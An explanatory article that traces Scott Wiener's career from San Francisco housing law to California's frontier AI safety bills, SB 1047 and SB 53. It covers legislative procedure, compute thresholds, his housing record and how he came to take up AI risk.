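# Scott Wiener: from housing law to the California AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53

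## Who is Scott Wiener, and what are SB 1047 and SB 53?

Scott Wiener is a Democratic politician and lawyer from San Francisco. He has represented the city in the California State Senate since 2016, and in November 2026 its voters elected him to the US House of Representatives. His reputation rests mostly on housing laws that force cities to allow more homes. He also wrote two bills on the dangers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later to the day. ("SB" stands for Senate Bill.)

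### From the city attorney's office to Congress

Wiener grew up in rural New Jersey in the 1980s, a closeted gay teenager in one of the area's few Jewish families. He told Mother Jones that this made politics feel like a matter of life and death. He studied at Duke University and Harvard Law School, spent a Fulbright year in Chile, and clerked for the New Jersey Supreme Court, according to CalMatters' profile *Scott Wiener*. He then moved to San Francisco and practiced law, first privately and then for nearly a decade as a deputy city attorney. In that job he represented the city in court and supervised a team of trial lawyers, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' page *Former Supervisor Scott Wiener*.

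Wiener won a seat on the Board of Supervisors, San Francisco's city council, in November 2010 and took office in January 2011. He represented District 8, which centers on the Castro, the city's historic gay neighborhood. In 2016 he moved up to the State Senate. His Senate district, District 11, covers all of San Francisco plus Broadmoor, Colma, Daly City and part of South San Francisco, according to Climate One's page *Scott Wiener*. About a million people live in the district. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there, so when Wiener writes a law about frontier AI, many of the people it binds are his constituents.

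AI is a small part of Senator Scott Wiener's work. His office's *Senator Wiener's Condensed Bio* credits him with more than 100 laws and lists his main subjects as housing, transportation, civil rights, criminal justice, clean energy and poverty, but not AI. CalMatters counted 56 bills of his in a single session, 33 of which had passed.

Term limits were about to end Wiener's time in the state Senate when he ran for the congressional seat that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had held since 1987. His opponent, city supervisor Connie Chan, conceded on November 4, 2026, as Torrez and Seldon (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Pelosi leaves the seat in January. The seat is for the 11th Congressional District, which is separate from state Senate District 11, though the two have most of their voters in common.

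### How a bill becomes law in California

Wiener was the author of both AI bills, which in California means the legislator who introduces a bill and carries it through the votes. Most bills of any size also have a sponsor. In Congress that word refers to a legislator, but in California it means an outside organization that proposes or formally backs a bill and helps to draft it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against the power of large companies. Senator Scott Wiener's office named these groups alongside the three senators who had signed on as coauthors in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Such outside involvement is normal in Sacramento. One of Wiener's best-known housing bills began as a memo by an activist,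 Brian Hanlon, who took the idea to two legislators and then helped to write the text.

A senator's bill starts in the Senate, where committees that specialize in its subject hear it first and can rewrite or kill it. The Appropriations Committee then reviews its cost to the state and often puts it on a holding list called the suspense file. SB 1047 went onto that list on May 6, 2024 and came off ten days later, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The full Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21, with seven members not voting.

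The bill then had to go through the same steps in the Assembly, which has 80 seats to the Senate's 40. The Assembly's privacy committee approved it 8–0 in June, and its judiciary committee approved it 9–1 in July. A senator cannot present a bill on the Assembly floor, so Assembly Member Bennett presented it for Wiener on August 28. Published accounts disagree about the result of the floor vote. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), lists 48 votes in favor and 16 against. Another 13 members who had answered the roll call that morning did not vote.

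Those members who did not vote matter more than they would in most legislatures, because a bill needs a majority of all the seats, 21 in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no. Wiener's bill to allow apartment buildings near transit, SB 79, had a much thinner margin than SB 1047. When it came up for its last Senate vote in September 2025, one expected supporter was out sick and another had pressed yes when she meant to abstain. The rules did not let her switch to an abstention, so her vote became a no. According to Mother Jones, the bill survived because a Republican from Bakersfield realized she had not voted yet. SB 1047 passed the legislature more easily, but the governor vetoed it.

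Both houses must agree on the same text before a bill goes to the governor. Because the Assembly had amended SB 1047, the Senate had to vote again on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. It accepted them on August 29. The official tally is 30–9, though Wiener's office announced it as 29–9. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, so opposition had grown even though Wiener had spent the summer amending it.

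The governor can then sign the bill or veto it. Two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, can override a veto. SB 1047 had passed with at least 27 votes in the Senate but fewer than 54 in the Assembly, and the legislature never held an override vote.

Bill numbering starts over with each two-year session. The Assembly's journal for August 28, 2024 mentions an unrelated SB 53 that the Senate had approved the day before. Wiener's SB 53 dates from the following session.

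### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A statute can't rely on that definition, because developers need to know before they build a model whether the law applies, and nobody can be sure how capable a model is until it exists. SB 1047 and SB 53 therefore identify frontier models mainly by the computing power used to train them. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusts its billions of internal numbers until it gets good at predicting and responding.

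The threshold in both bills is 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs), a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Each operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. A leading AI chip of 2024 could do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need about 3,000 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand chips at full speed would need about four months. Real training runs would take longer because they never use their chips at full speed.

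Compute has some advantages as a legal test. A company has to plan and pay for its chips in advance, so it can work out before training whether the law will cover its model. This mattered for SB 1047 because some of its duties applied before training started. Compute also tracks ability fairly well, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and its high cost keeps small companies out of the law's reach. When Wiener introduced SB 1047, his office estimated in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that a 10^26 FLOP run would cost over $100 million and produce a model substantially more powerful than any then in existence. He aimed the bill at the next generation of models rather than those already in use.

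Training compute is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is, because it doesn't measure what the model can do. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold may miss a dangerous model. Falling chip prices create the opposite problem by letting companies that nobody had in mind reach the threshold. The drafters evidently expected these problems, because each bill has a way to revise its definitions. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to issue updated rules every year from 2027. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology only recommends changes each year, and the legislature decides whether to make them.

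### What counts as a catastrophe

Both bills concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that an AI model contributes to mass casualties or very large damage. SB 1047's term for such an outcome was "critical harm." Many problems people associate with AI fall outside this category, including biased decisions, fake videos and lost jobs. Wiener's office conceded at the outset that SB 1047 would not address all of AI's harms.

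Misuse is one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone could use a model to get the expertise they lack to build a biological or chemical weapon, or to break into the computers that run a power grid. Wiener's public case focused almost entirely on misuse. His office's announcements of the bill, its final passage and its veto all warn of weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the later two also warn of automated crime.

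A less familiar danger is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. This could happen without anyone meaning harm. Wiener's announcements leave this danger out, but legislators heard about it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opened with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned that losing control of autonomous systems could end in human extinction. SB 1047 would also have required developers, before training a model, to have the ability to shut it down completely. That requirement makes most sense as a protection against loss of control.

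People disagreed then about how seriously to take all this, and they still do. Wiener's office cited a survey in which 70 percent of AI researchers wanted their field to give safety more priority, and 73 percent had "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. The survey is decent evidence that the worry was common among people who build these systems, but it doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. A researcher could have "substantial" concern while thinking the odds were quite low.

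### The two bills in brief

SB 1047 was at its core a liability law that would have made developers answer in court for harm they failed to take care to prevent. A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training a frontier model and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters' page *SB 1047*.

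SB 53 is a transparency law that makes companies disclose how they handle catastrophic risk but leaves most of the choices to them. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, their written plans for testing models and responding to the results. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise safety concerns, as Governor Newsom's office explained in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

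The two labels are useful but slightly oversimplify the bills. SB 1047 also had disclosure rules, including outside audits and incident reports to the attorney general. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek civil penalties from a company that does not comply. Both bills also include a less contentious plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups that cannot afford to rent thousands of chips.

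Wiener's response to the veto suggested he would try again. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, his office quoted him calling the decision a setback and promising to work the next year with the group of AI experts Newsom had called on for advice. He introduced SB 53 just over three months later.

The sequence began with SB 294, an intent bill that preceded SB 1047. An intent bill states what the legislature means to do and is published to draw comments before anyone writes the full text.

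| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener introduces SB 294, the intent bill on AI safety |
| February 7, 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| May 21, 2024 | The Senate passes SB 1047, 32–1 |
| August 28, 2024 | The Assembly passes an amended SB 1047, 48–16 |
| August 29, 2024 | The Senate concurs, 30–9 (29–9 in Wiener's announcement) |
| September 29, 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 7, 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
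| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| November 2026 | San Francisco elects Wiener to Congress |

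## What was his record on housing and technology before AI?

Wiener's housing bills are based on the view that California's cities have made it too hard to build homes and that the state should overrule them. Cities control what gets built through zoning, the local rules on how tall and dense buildings can be. In the 1970s, Los Angeles had about 2.8 million people and zoning that allowed for 10.5 million. The city then cut that capacity to 4.1 million, Mother Jones reported, and its population today is 3.9 million. San Francisco adopted similar limits. Even where zoning allowed apartments, developers could face a long series of public meetings where neighbors objected to shadows, traffic or lost parking. State officials estimate that California needs about 2.5 million more homes.

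As a city supervisor, Wiener had begun meeting leaders of the YIMBY ("Yes in my backyard") movement, which campaigns for more homes, especially in expensive cities. Its activists at first backed one project at a time. Brian Hanlon, whose memo became one of Wiener's bills, came to think this could never work in places like Beverly Hills, which would not allow apartments voluntarily. The alternative was preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. Wiener could try this once he moved to the state Senate.

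### Faster approvals, then taller buildings

California gives every city a target for new homes. SB 35, which passed in 2017, lets developers of apartment buildings skip most of the usual review in cities that have fallen behind. Under this process, known as by-right or ministerial approval, planners must approve a project that complies with the city's written rules, even if neighbors object. In return, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A California housing law led to thousands of new homes, report says* (2023), the developer must build in an area that already has development, follow labor standards that often mean a unionized workforce, and make some of the homes affordable, with the share depending on how far behind the city is.

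SB 35 did not change zoning, so a city could still refuse apartments on a street where it allowed only detached houses. SB 827, a 2018 bill, would have forced cities to allow denser housing within half a mile of transit hubs and a quarter mile of bus lines, according to The Star's *Tech execs back California bill that aims to build more housing* (2018).

The Los Angeles City Council voted unanimously to oppose SB 827, and the mayor of Berkeley called it a declaration of war. In *Opposing California State Senate Bill 827 (Wiener)* (2018), Wiener's former colleagues on the San Francisco Board of Supervisors objected that the bill would override local planning and weaken the city's ability to get public benefits in return for development. Wiener redefined which transit stops counted and cut the height that cities would have to allow from 85 feet to 55, according to Streetsblog LA's *Amendments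 to SB 827 Help Push Transit Housing Bill Forward* (2018). The bill still failed at its first committee hearing.

Other parts of Wiener's housing program passed during the fight over SB 827. Its companion bill, SB 828, changed how state and regional bodies calculate each city's housing target. According to his office's *Senator Wiener's Work on Transportation & Housing*, the change was meant to rely more on data and give wealthy towns less room to lobby for lower targets. Because the earlier SB 35 applies only to cities that miss their targets, the way the state sets them affects how many cities that law covers.

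Nancy Skinner, then a state senator from Berkeley, also took advantage of the uproar. She had already made it easier to get permits for backyard cottages. Now she and her adviser Denise Pinkston pushed a bill to stop cities from refusing projects that met local zoning rules. Skinner told Mother Jones that Wiener's "flamethrower bill" gave them the opening, because nobody worried about small changes while he was proposing apartment towers.

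Wiener tried again in 2019 and 2020 with SB 50, a similar bill adjusted to win a few more votes. It never passed the Senate, but parts of it became law in other bills, mostly as limits on how cities and residents could block new housing. His next success, SB 10 in 2021, was much milder. It gives cities an optional, faster way to allow buildings of up to ten homes in a neighborhood. But a disputed provision lets a city council, by a two-thirds vote, override zoning limits that local voters adopted by initiative.

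For the second time, an ambitious bill had drawn all the attention and failed, while parts of it became law through less conspicuous bills. The record suggests that Wiener adapted as he went rather than following a master plan. He said in 2018 that he expected SB 827 to change and could not be sure it would pass. When Hanlon asked him in 2024 to try the transit idea again, he was skeptical because of the "battle scars" from the earlier attempts. He changed his mind because the legislature had many new members, housing costs had risen further and Los Angeles had built more transit.

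### What it took to pass SB 79

Wiener introduced the new bill, SB 79, on January 15, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB79* (2025). He had introduced SB 53 eight days earlier, so he began the year by retrying the two biggest proposals he had failed to turn into law. Hanlon's organization, California YIMBY, was one of SB 79's five sponsors.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 79* (2025), sorts transit stops into two tiers by how much service they get. Near each kind of stop, on land zoned for homes or businesses, a city can't set its limits any lower than these:

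| Type of stop | Within a quarter mile | From a quarter to half a mile, in cities of at least 35,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: subways and similar heavy rail, or commuter rail with at least 72 trains a day | 75 feet, 120 homes per acre | 65 feet, 100 homes per acre |
| Tier 2: light rail, commuter rail with at least 48 trains a day, or bus rapid transit | 65 feet, 100 homes per acre | 55 feet, 80 homes per acre |

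A 75-foot building has about seven stories, and one right next to a station can be 20 feet taller. From 2027, a city that refuses a qualifying project in an area the state rates as "high-resource" is presumed to have broken state housing law and is immediately liable for penalties.

Wiener amended SB 79 thirteen times to get it through the legislature, and no other policy bill that year was amended as often, according to LAist's *SB79 heads to Newsom. Bill allows for denser housing around transit hubs*. Most of the changes were concessions to particular opponents.

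Some of the changes limited where the bill applies. SB 79 covers only counties with more than 15 passenger rail stations, which leaves eight of the state's 58 counties. Wealthy Marin County, just north of San Francisco, is exempt. The 2018 bill had covered every major bus line, but SB 79 covers only buses that run in their own lanes and meet several other standards. In small cities, the law applies only within a quarter mile of a station. According to LAist, the county limit probably softened opposition from rural and suburban legislators. Shannon Grove, the Republican whose late vote saved the bill, represents Bakersfield, which is outside the eight counties.

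The State Building and Construction Trades Council dropped its opposition to SB 79 in exchange for a rule that union workers must build anything over 85 feet or on land that a transit agency owns, according to California YIMBY's *YIMBYs Craft Labor Deal for SB 79*. The rule was probably a small concession on private land, because the bill's standard height limits stop at 75 feet and only buildings right next to a Tier 1 station can go above 85.

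Tenant groups feared that developers would tear down cheap apartments to build expensive ones. Wiener's bill barred projects that would demolish rent-controlled buildings of more than two homes if tenants had lived there in the past seven years. It also required projects with more than ten homes to reserve some for people on low incomes, starting at 7 percent if those homes go to the very poorest. Lower-income neighborhoods got until at least 2032 to prepare. Several tenant groups then dropped their opposition in the last week before the vote. Aisha Wahab, who chaired the Senate's housing committee and had voted against the bill three times, spoke in favor of it on the floor.

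Cities can also write their own plan and shift density between sites, as long as the total stays the same. Cities that had already planned for many apartments near transit can keep those plans for several years.

Wiener had no votes to spare on SB 79. According to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 79* (2025), the bill passed the housing committee with 6 of 11 votes, the local government committee with 4 of 7, including Wiener's own, and the appropriations committee with 4 of 7. The full Senate passed it in June with 21 of 40. After three more months of amendments, it again got 21 votes. Wahab now supported it, but two of June's supporters no longer did. The later concessions did not widen Wiener's majority, but he would have lost without the votes they brought in. Jesse Arreguín, who had called SB 827 a declaration of war when he was mayor of Berkeley, was now a senator and voted for SB 79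 in two committees and on the floor in June.

Wiener agreed to apply his housing rules to a much smaller area, but he gave up little of the building height. The amended SB 827 would have required cities to allow buildings up to 55 feet tall, which is also the lowest height limit in SB 79. He told Mother Jones that he would sometimes accept changes that harm a policy if the harm is limited.

SB 79 took effect on July 1, 2026. California YIMBY's *SB 79, One Month In* (2026) counted 15 proposed projects in five cities, with at least several hundred homes in total. That was a faster pace than developer Mott Smith had predicted when he told LAist that he expected 20 to 30 projects statewide in five years. But the projects were still only proposals, and none of the five cities was large. San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego had all used the law's exemptions to limit its reach. San Francisco,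 Wiener's own city, raised the density it allowed in some neighborhoods to half of what SB 79 requires, which was just enough to delay the rest until the early 2030s.

Smaller cities were more brazen. Burlingame put over a third of its planned capacity on a high school, a park and the railroad tracks. Oceanside declared that a vacant lot next to its train station had no walking path to the station. California YIMBY helped write SB 79 and has an interest in showing that it works, which makes its complaints about the loopholes more believable.

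### Laws passed and homes built

By the usual measure, Wiener has been an exceptionally effective legislator. The Center for Effective Lawmaking, run by political scientists at the University of Virginia and Vanderbilt University, scores state legislators on fifteen metrics covering how many bills they introduce, how far the bills get and how substantial they are. The average score in each chamber is 1.0. *Highlights from the 2023-2024 California Legislative Session Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden, Wiseman and Higginson-Rollins, 2025) gave Wiener 1.53, the highest score in the state Senate. He introduced 39 bills, of which 33 passed the Senate and 21 became law.

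His score was about 40 percent above the average for majority-party senators, but he stands out more for the kind of law he passes. Craig Volden, who co-directs the center, told Mother Jones that seven of the 21 laws counted as "substantive and significant", four times as many as a typical majority-party senator passes. Scores also depend heavily on the number of bills. Philip Ting, an Assembly member from San Francisco, scored 4.77 after introducing 168 bills.

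The scores don't measure what a law does after the governor signs it. Aaron Peskin, who spent almost 20 years on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors and often opposed Wiener there, told Mother Jones that judged on performance, the housing laws haven't "amounted to a hill of beans." He thinks homes get built when the economy is booming and interest rates and construction costs are low, or when the state or federal government pays for them. He also objects to Wiener's approach, saying that most San Franciscans do want more housing, but that doesn't mean they want the state to impose it without consulting them.

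In reply, Wiener points to research from the University of California, Berkeley, on SB 35. The Terner Center for Housing Innovation (2023) reviewed cities' reports on housing applications and interviewed 29 planners, developers, lawyers and state officials. It found 156 projects under SB 35 between 2018 and 2021, totaling 18,215 homes. Nearly two-thirds of the projects consisted entirely of homes for people on lower incomes. San Francisco planner Carly Grob told the Los Angeles Times that such projects had previously gone through the same process as any other building, and that the law sped them up "to an enormous extent."

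This is good evidence that SB 35 gets used and saves time, but weaker evidence against Peskin. Cities had approved or were still considering the 18,215 homes, and some would surely have gone ahead without the law. The number is also small compared with the need. State officials said in 2023 that California had to plan for 2.5 million homes over eight years, or more than 300,000 a year. SB 35 projects averaged about 4,500 homes a year, roughly 1.5 percent of that.

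Ryan Finnigan, one of the Berkeley researchers, said so many of the projects were affordable housing because using SB 35 adds little to their costs. They often use public money, which already comes with labor standards like the ones the law requires. That partly supports Peskin, since the law seems to work best where the government is already paying. But it also means that public money pays for more housing when a city can't delay a project.

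Other results support Peskin's doubts about Wiener's laws in particular. SB 9, which Wiener co-authored in 2021, lets homeowners put up to four homes on a single-family lot, and both sides expected it to transform the suburbs. Four years later it had produced very few homes. The state's main success has been backyard cottages, with more than 80,000 permits, which have added more homes than any of Wiener's own laws, according to Mother Jones. Skinner did much of the legislative work on the cottages. Wiener says that housing laws always start slowly because people need time to learn how to use them, and he expects SB 79 to take years to make a measurable difference. That is plausible, but most of the case for his housing record still rests on what he expects the laws to do.

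### Technology companies as allies

Until SB 1047, Wiener got on well with San Francisco's technology industry. As a supervisor he favored light regulation of Uber and Airbnb, then young companies that conflicted with city rules on taxis and short-term rentals. Positions like this made him a "moderate" in San Francisco, where nearly everyone in politics is a Democrat and the label mostly means being comfortable with business. His first campaign for supervisor coincided with an influx of technology money into the city, and large donations from technology and real estate followed.

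Housing brought Wiener closer to the technology industry. In January 2018, more than 125 technology executives and investors, including the chief executives of Salesforce, Twitter, Lyft and Yelp, signed a letter supporting SB 827. They wrote that the housing shortage "imperils our ability to hire employees and grow our companies" (California YIMBY, *California Tech Leaders Support SB 827*, 2018). The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Twitter's Jack Dorsey and the founders of the payments company Stripe gave money to the wider pro-housing movement, and Facebook said it supported this kind of legislation. The movement also received money from donors in effective altruism, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.

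Critics thought the technology industry had all but bought his support. Housing Is A Human Right, an advocacy group that opposed his transit bills, called Wiener one of the industry's "key agents" and counted $554,235 in campaign money to him from large technology companies since 2015. The group was campaigning against SB 50 when it published that figure and had an incentive to count broadly, but nobody disputes that the industry gave him a lot of money.

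The money doesn't show that the industry dictated his views. He was meeting YIMBY organizers before he reached the Senate, and he says he chose housing because few other politicians were working on it. An industry that can't find homes for its employees would naturally support a politician who wants to build them. He and the industry agreed on housing, the subject that mattered most to both, so their alliance wasn't seriously tested until SB 1047, when he lost some of these supporters.

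### Rules for companies

Wiener supported some regulation of business. In 2018, the year technology executives lined up behind SB 827, he also wrote SB 822, California's net neutrality law, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic alike and bars them from blocking or slowing down websites they choose. The Federal Communications Commission had repealed the national rule and tried to forbid states from writing their own. A court threw out that prohibition, and California's law survived. The law mainly applies to phone and cable companies, though, not the software firms in Wiener's district.

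Two of his other laws made companies disclose information against their wishes. As a supervisor, he passed an ordinance that required health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks. Later, in the Senate, he wrote a law that makes large corporations report their carbon emissions. Opponents of the carbon law argued that it violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to say something, which is known as compelled speech.

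Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) discussed what happened to the two laws on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law. San Francisco repealed the soda warnings because it was losing in court. The carbon law was going into effect, and Wiener said the courts had so far rejected the Chamber of Commerce's challenge. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, explained the usual test, from *Zauderer*, a 1980s Supreme Court case. Under that test, the government can make a business disclose information if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the requirement relates to a legitimate public purpose.

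The test helps explain why the two laws fared differently in court. A soda warning puts a government message that the company can dispute inside the company's own advertisement, while an emissions report is a set of figures. Wiener thinks the courts have gone much too far in protecting corporate speech. He argued that if requiring a company to report on safety or climate is compelled speech, then so is requiring it to file accounts for its investors, a conclusion he considers absurd. By the time he wrote SB 53, he had lost one disclosure law to litigation and had another that was holding up. SB 53 looks much more like the emissions law, since it mostly requires companies to publish their own safety plans rather than print a government warning.

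### One principle or two?

As a senator, Wiener removes rules for builders and writes new ones for technology companies. His explanation, as Mukherjee summarized it after a podcast interview, is that government should regulate more where there is too little regulation and less where there is too much. In his view, housing has too much red tape and technology has far too few rules.

Nobody favors too much regulation, but people disagree about which industries have too much, and the formula as it stands gives no way to tell.

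"Overregulated" is also a loose description of the problem his housing laws address. SB 79 lifts a city's height limit but adds rules on wages, affordable homes and demolition, and leaves fire and safety standards in place. Wiener also co-authored a statewide cap on rents and a law that stops landlords from evicting tenants without just cause. He mainly objects to a system in which local officials and neighbors can refuse or delay individual buildings. He made the same complaint about clean energy on *Scaling Laws*, where he called it "humiliating" that Texas and Florida produce more of it than California and blamed the state's habit of putting unnecessary obstacles in its own way.

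I think a better candidate for a single principle is who pays for a decision.

Wiener wants the state to step in when the people making a decision avoid most of the harm it causes. A neighborhood that blocks apartments keeps its views and parking, while the people who would have lived there face higher rents and longer commutes, and most of them can't vote in that city. A company that skips safety tests likewise gets its product out sooner and leaves the public with the risk. The same reasoning covers soda, carbon emissions and net neutrality. The legislature wrote it into SB 79, which declares housing near transit a matter of statewide concern and not a municipal affair.

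This reading would also explain his views on preemption. His housing laws override cities, but he fought a federal attempt to override California on net neutrality and later objected to similar attempts on AI. These positions are consistent if he cares less about which level of government decides than about whether any government protects the people who would otherwise be harmed. In the net neutrality case, the federal government wanted to drop its own rule and stop the states from replacing it.

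The principle leaves open how much proof of harm to require, and on this point Wiener does treat housing and AI differently. He has little patience with people who would stop a building because of what it might do to a neighborhood, but he wants AI companies to take precautions against catastrophes that have never happened. A homeowner worried about a seven-story building next door could fairly say that she is only asking for the same caution.

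One can reasonably reply to her that an ugly building is a much smaller harm than an engineered epidemic, and that writing a safety plan should delay an AI company far less than years of hearings delay an apartment building. But these replies depend on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how burdensome the precautions would be. Wiener could not have learned either from his work on housing, so he had to learn about both from people who worked on AI.

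## How did he come to take up AI risk in 2023?

Wiener learned about AI risk from people in his own city's AI industry, which was still small. *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a team of 160 in 2023, in a 17,000-square-foot building in Jackson Square. That is a tiny share of his constituents, and Wiener said in 2025 that AI still didn't matter to San Franciscans the way housing does. But representing the district in 2023 gave him the chance to meet the people building the technology.

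### The AI companies in his district

The AI industry was already concentrated around San Francisco. Axios' *AI boom's big winners are all in four states* (2023) reported that the San Francisco metropolitan area had the most job postings for generative AI in the year to July 2023, and that 15 areas had 60 percent of the postings. The figures came from the Brookings Institution, which counted San Jose separately. By August 2024, the city of San Francisco alone had 20 of the 50 private AI companies that Forbes considered most promising, according to KQED. Wiener's office said California had 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies.

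Some of the companies that a frontier AI law would bind, including Google and Meta, have their headquarters south of his district. San Francisco's chief economist, Ted Egan (2026), sorted the city's AI industry into layers in *AI's Role in San Francisco's Economic Recovery*. OpenAI and Anthropic build the large models, Scale and Databricks provide data and software, and companies such as Sierra, Harvey and Perplexity sell products that run on AI. The big chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, are elsewhere.

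All of this has become much larger since 2023. Anthropic's total staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026. Kaufman puts the company's space in the Financial District at nearly a million square feet, some of which it will move into during 2027. In March 2026, AI companies occupied 7 million square feet in the city, about 7 percent of its office stock, according to The Real Deal's *SF AI Office Boom Meets Immigration Labor Warning* (2026). The share reached 10 percent later that year, according to CRE Daily's *AI Now Occupies 10% of San Francisco's Office Market*. San Francisco companies received 60 percent of the venture capital invested in American AI from 2023 through 2025. In 2025, some 2,500 startups in the city raised nearly $190 billion, Mission Local (2026) reported.

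The wider Bay Area's share is larger still. Its companies received 75 percent of American AI funding in 2025, and 60 percent of the world's, according to the Bay Area Council Economic Institute (2026). The region had 13 percent of the country's AI job postings in Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), but 2.7 percent of metropolitan employment, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named 'AI Star Hub' in Brookings Report*.

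So far the money has brought San Francisco few jobs. Egan compared the AI boom of 2023–25 with the technology boom of 2011–13. Bay Area companies raised about six times as much venture capital in the AI boom, adjusted for inflation, but the city lost 17,900 technology jobs, whereas it gained 19,800 in the earlier boom. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, since in April he had put it at more than 30,000. He thinks the main reason is that older technology companies shrank while AI companies employed far fewer people.

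The boom has, however, made Wiener's older problem, housing, worse. In February 2024, he told Albergotti (2024), in *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, that AI felt calmer than the dot-com boom. When he arrived in 1997, he went to see an ordinary apartment and found a line down the block and people trying to bribe the landlord. In 2024, he thought rents were too high but "not off the charts." By the summer of 2026, San Francisco had the highest and fastest-growing rents of the 100 largest American cities. Egan blames sudden demand in a city that is slow to build. *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2026) reports that asking rents rose 14 percent between March and July.

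### Dinners and salons

In October 2025, Wiener gave Frazier and colleagues his fullest account of how he got involved. He said that people he respected and trusted, including AI lab employees and startup founders, asked him to talk about AI safety. He then went to a series of dinners and salons where the guests discussed what they were building, what excited them and what worried them. They wanted to explore a policy approach, and he began talking to many more people about what one might look like.

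When the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him the same question in July 2024, he dated the first gatherings to early 2023. His other statements are consistent with this. He told Albergotti in February 2024 that he had spent nearly a year in meetings, and he said in August 2024, in *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), that he had started work a year and a half before.

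Wiener remembers the guests as "really impressive AI minds." Cade Metz and Cecilia Kang described them a little more modestly in a New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished. They wrote of "A.I. salons" where young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the future of the technology.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups that later sponsored SB 1047, gave Rodriguez a similar account on *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*. He thought Wiener had become interested on his own, by talking to people in a city where AI risk comes up constantly at parties. Wiener published an outline before looking for organizations to turn it into a full bill. Calvin offered this as his impression, and his employer benefits if people believe the idea was Wiener's own.

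Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that someone asked an ex-girlfriend of his to explain AI risk to a state senator. He says she hadn't known that states had senators, and worked out what to say in the car on the way to the senator's office. A few months later, she heard that the senator had taken her words to heart and was thinking hard about how to help. Alexander doesn't name her, date the meeting or say who asked her to go. He presents the meeting as one part of the story and accepts that the salons were another.

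None of these people names a host or guest at the dinners. They agree that Wiener's interest came from talking with people in the city's AI circles, and those who give dates put it in 2023. But they differ on who made contact first. In 2025 Wiener said others had approached him, but he had earlier told Piper that he "started talking" to technologists and founders. In Alexander's account, somebody thought it worth sending a person to brief him. The difference matters to the later charge that outsiders steered him, but the public evidence isn't good enough to settle it.

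Most of the detail also comes from Wiener himself, in interviews he gave after SB 1047 had drawn opposition. By then it helped him to stress that the idea had come from inside the industry. But his office had already mentioned consulting "experts in industry and academia" in September 2023, when nobody was attacking him over AI, so he didn't invent this version to answer his critics.

### Why promises were not enough

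Wiener recalls that people at the dinners were bothered that too little was happening and that everyone was relying on non-binding pledges from the labs. Leading AI companies promised in July 2023, at the White House's request, to test their models for dangers before release. Another group of companies signed up on September 12, the day before Wiener published his outline, according to GovTech's *AI Bill Could Create State Agency to Regulate the Tech*. The July promises came months after the first dinners, so Wiener's account probably combines worries from different parts of the year.

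According to Calvin, people who worked at AI labs wanted a law to restrain those labs because safety is a collective action problem, in which each company does what makes sense for itself and the result is bad for everyone. A lab that spends an extra two months on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a careful lab has a reason to hurry. A pledge doesn't remove that reason, because a company can weaken or abandon its pledge when the competition gets close, but a law holds competitors to the same rule.

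Wiener made a simpler version of the argument to Albergotti. He said that outsiders don't know exactly what the labs are doing, and that some labs take safety more seriously than others. He mentioned one large corporation whose safety protocols had caused concern but refused to name it, which makes the example impossible to check.

Wiener wanted to act quickly because of earlier fights over technology. When he announced the outline, he said society had made a mistake by letting social media spread without first evaluating the risks, and that doing the same with AI would have far worse consequences. He gave Piper the example of data privacy. California passed a privacy law in 2018, over objections that it would destroy innovation, but Congress never has. In his August 2024 interview, he blamed the technology industry for this and said that, apart from a ban on TikTok, Congress had not passed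 a major technology law since the 1990s. He told TIME he would prefer strong federal rules on AI, but after privacy and net neutrality, he didn't expect to get them.

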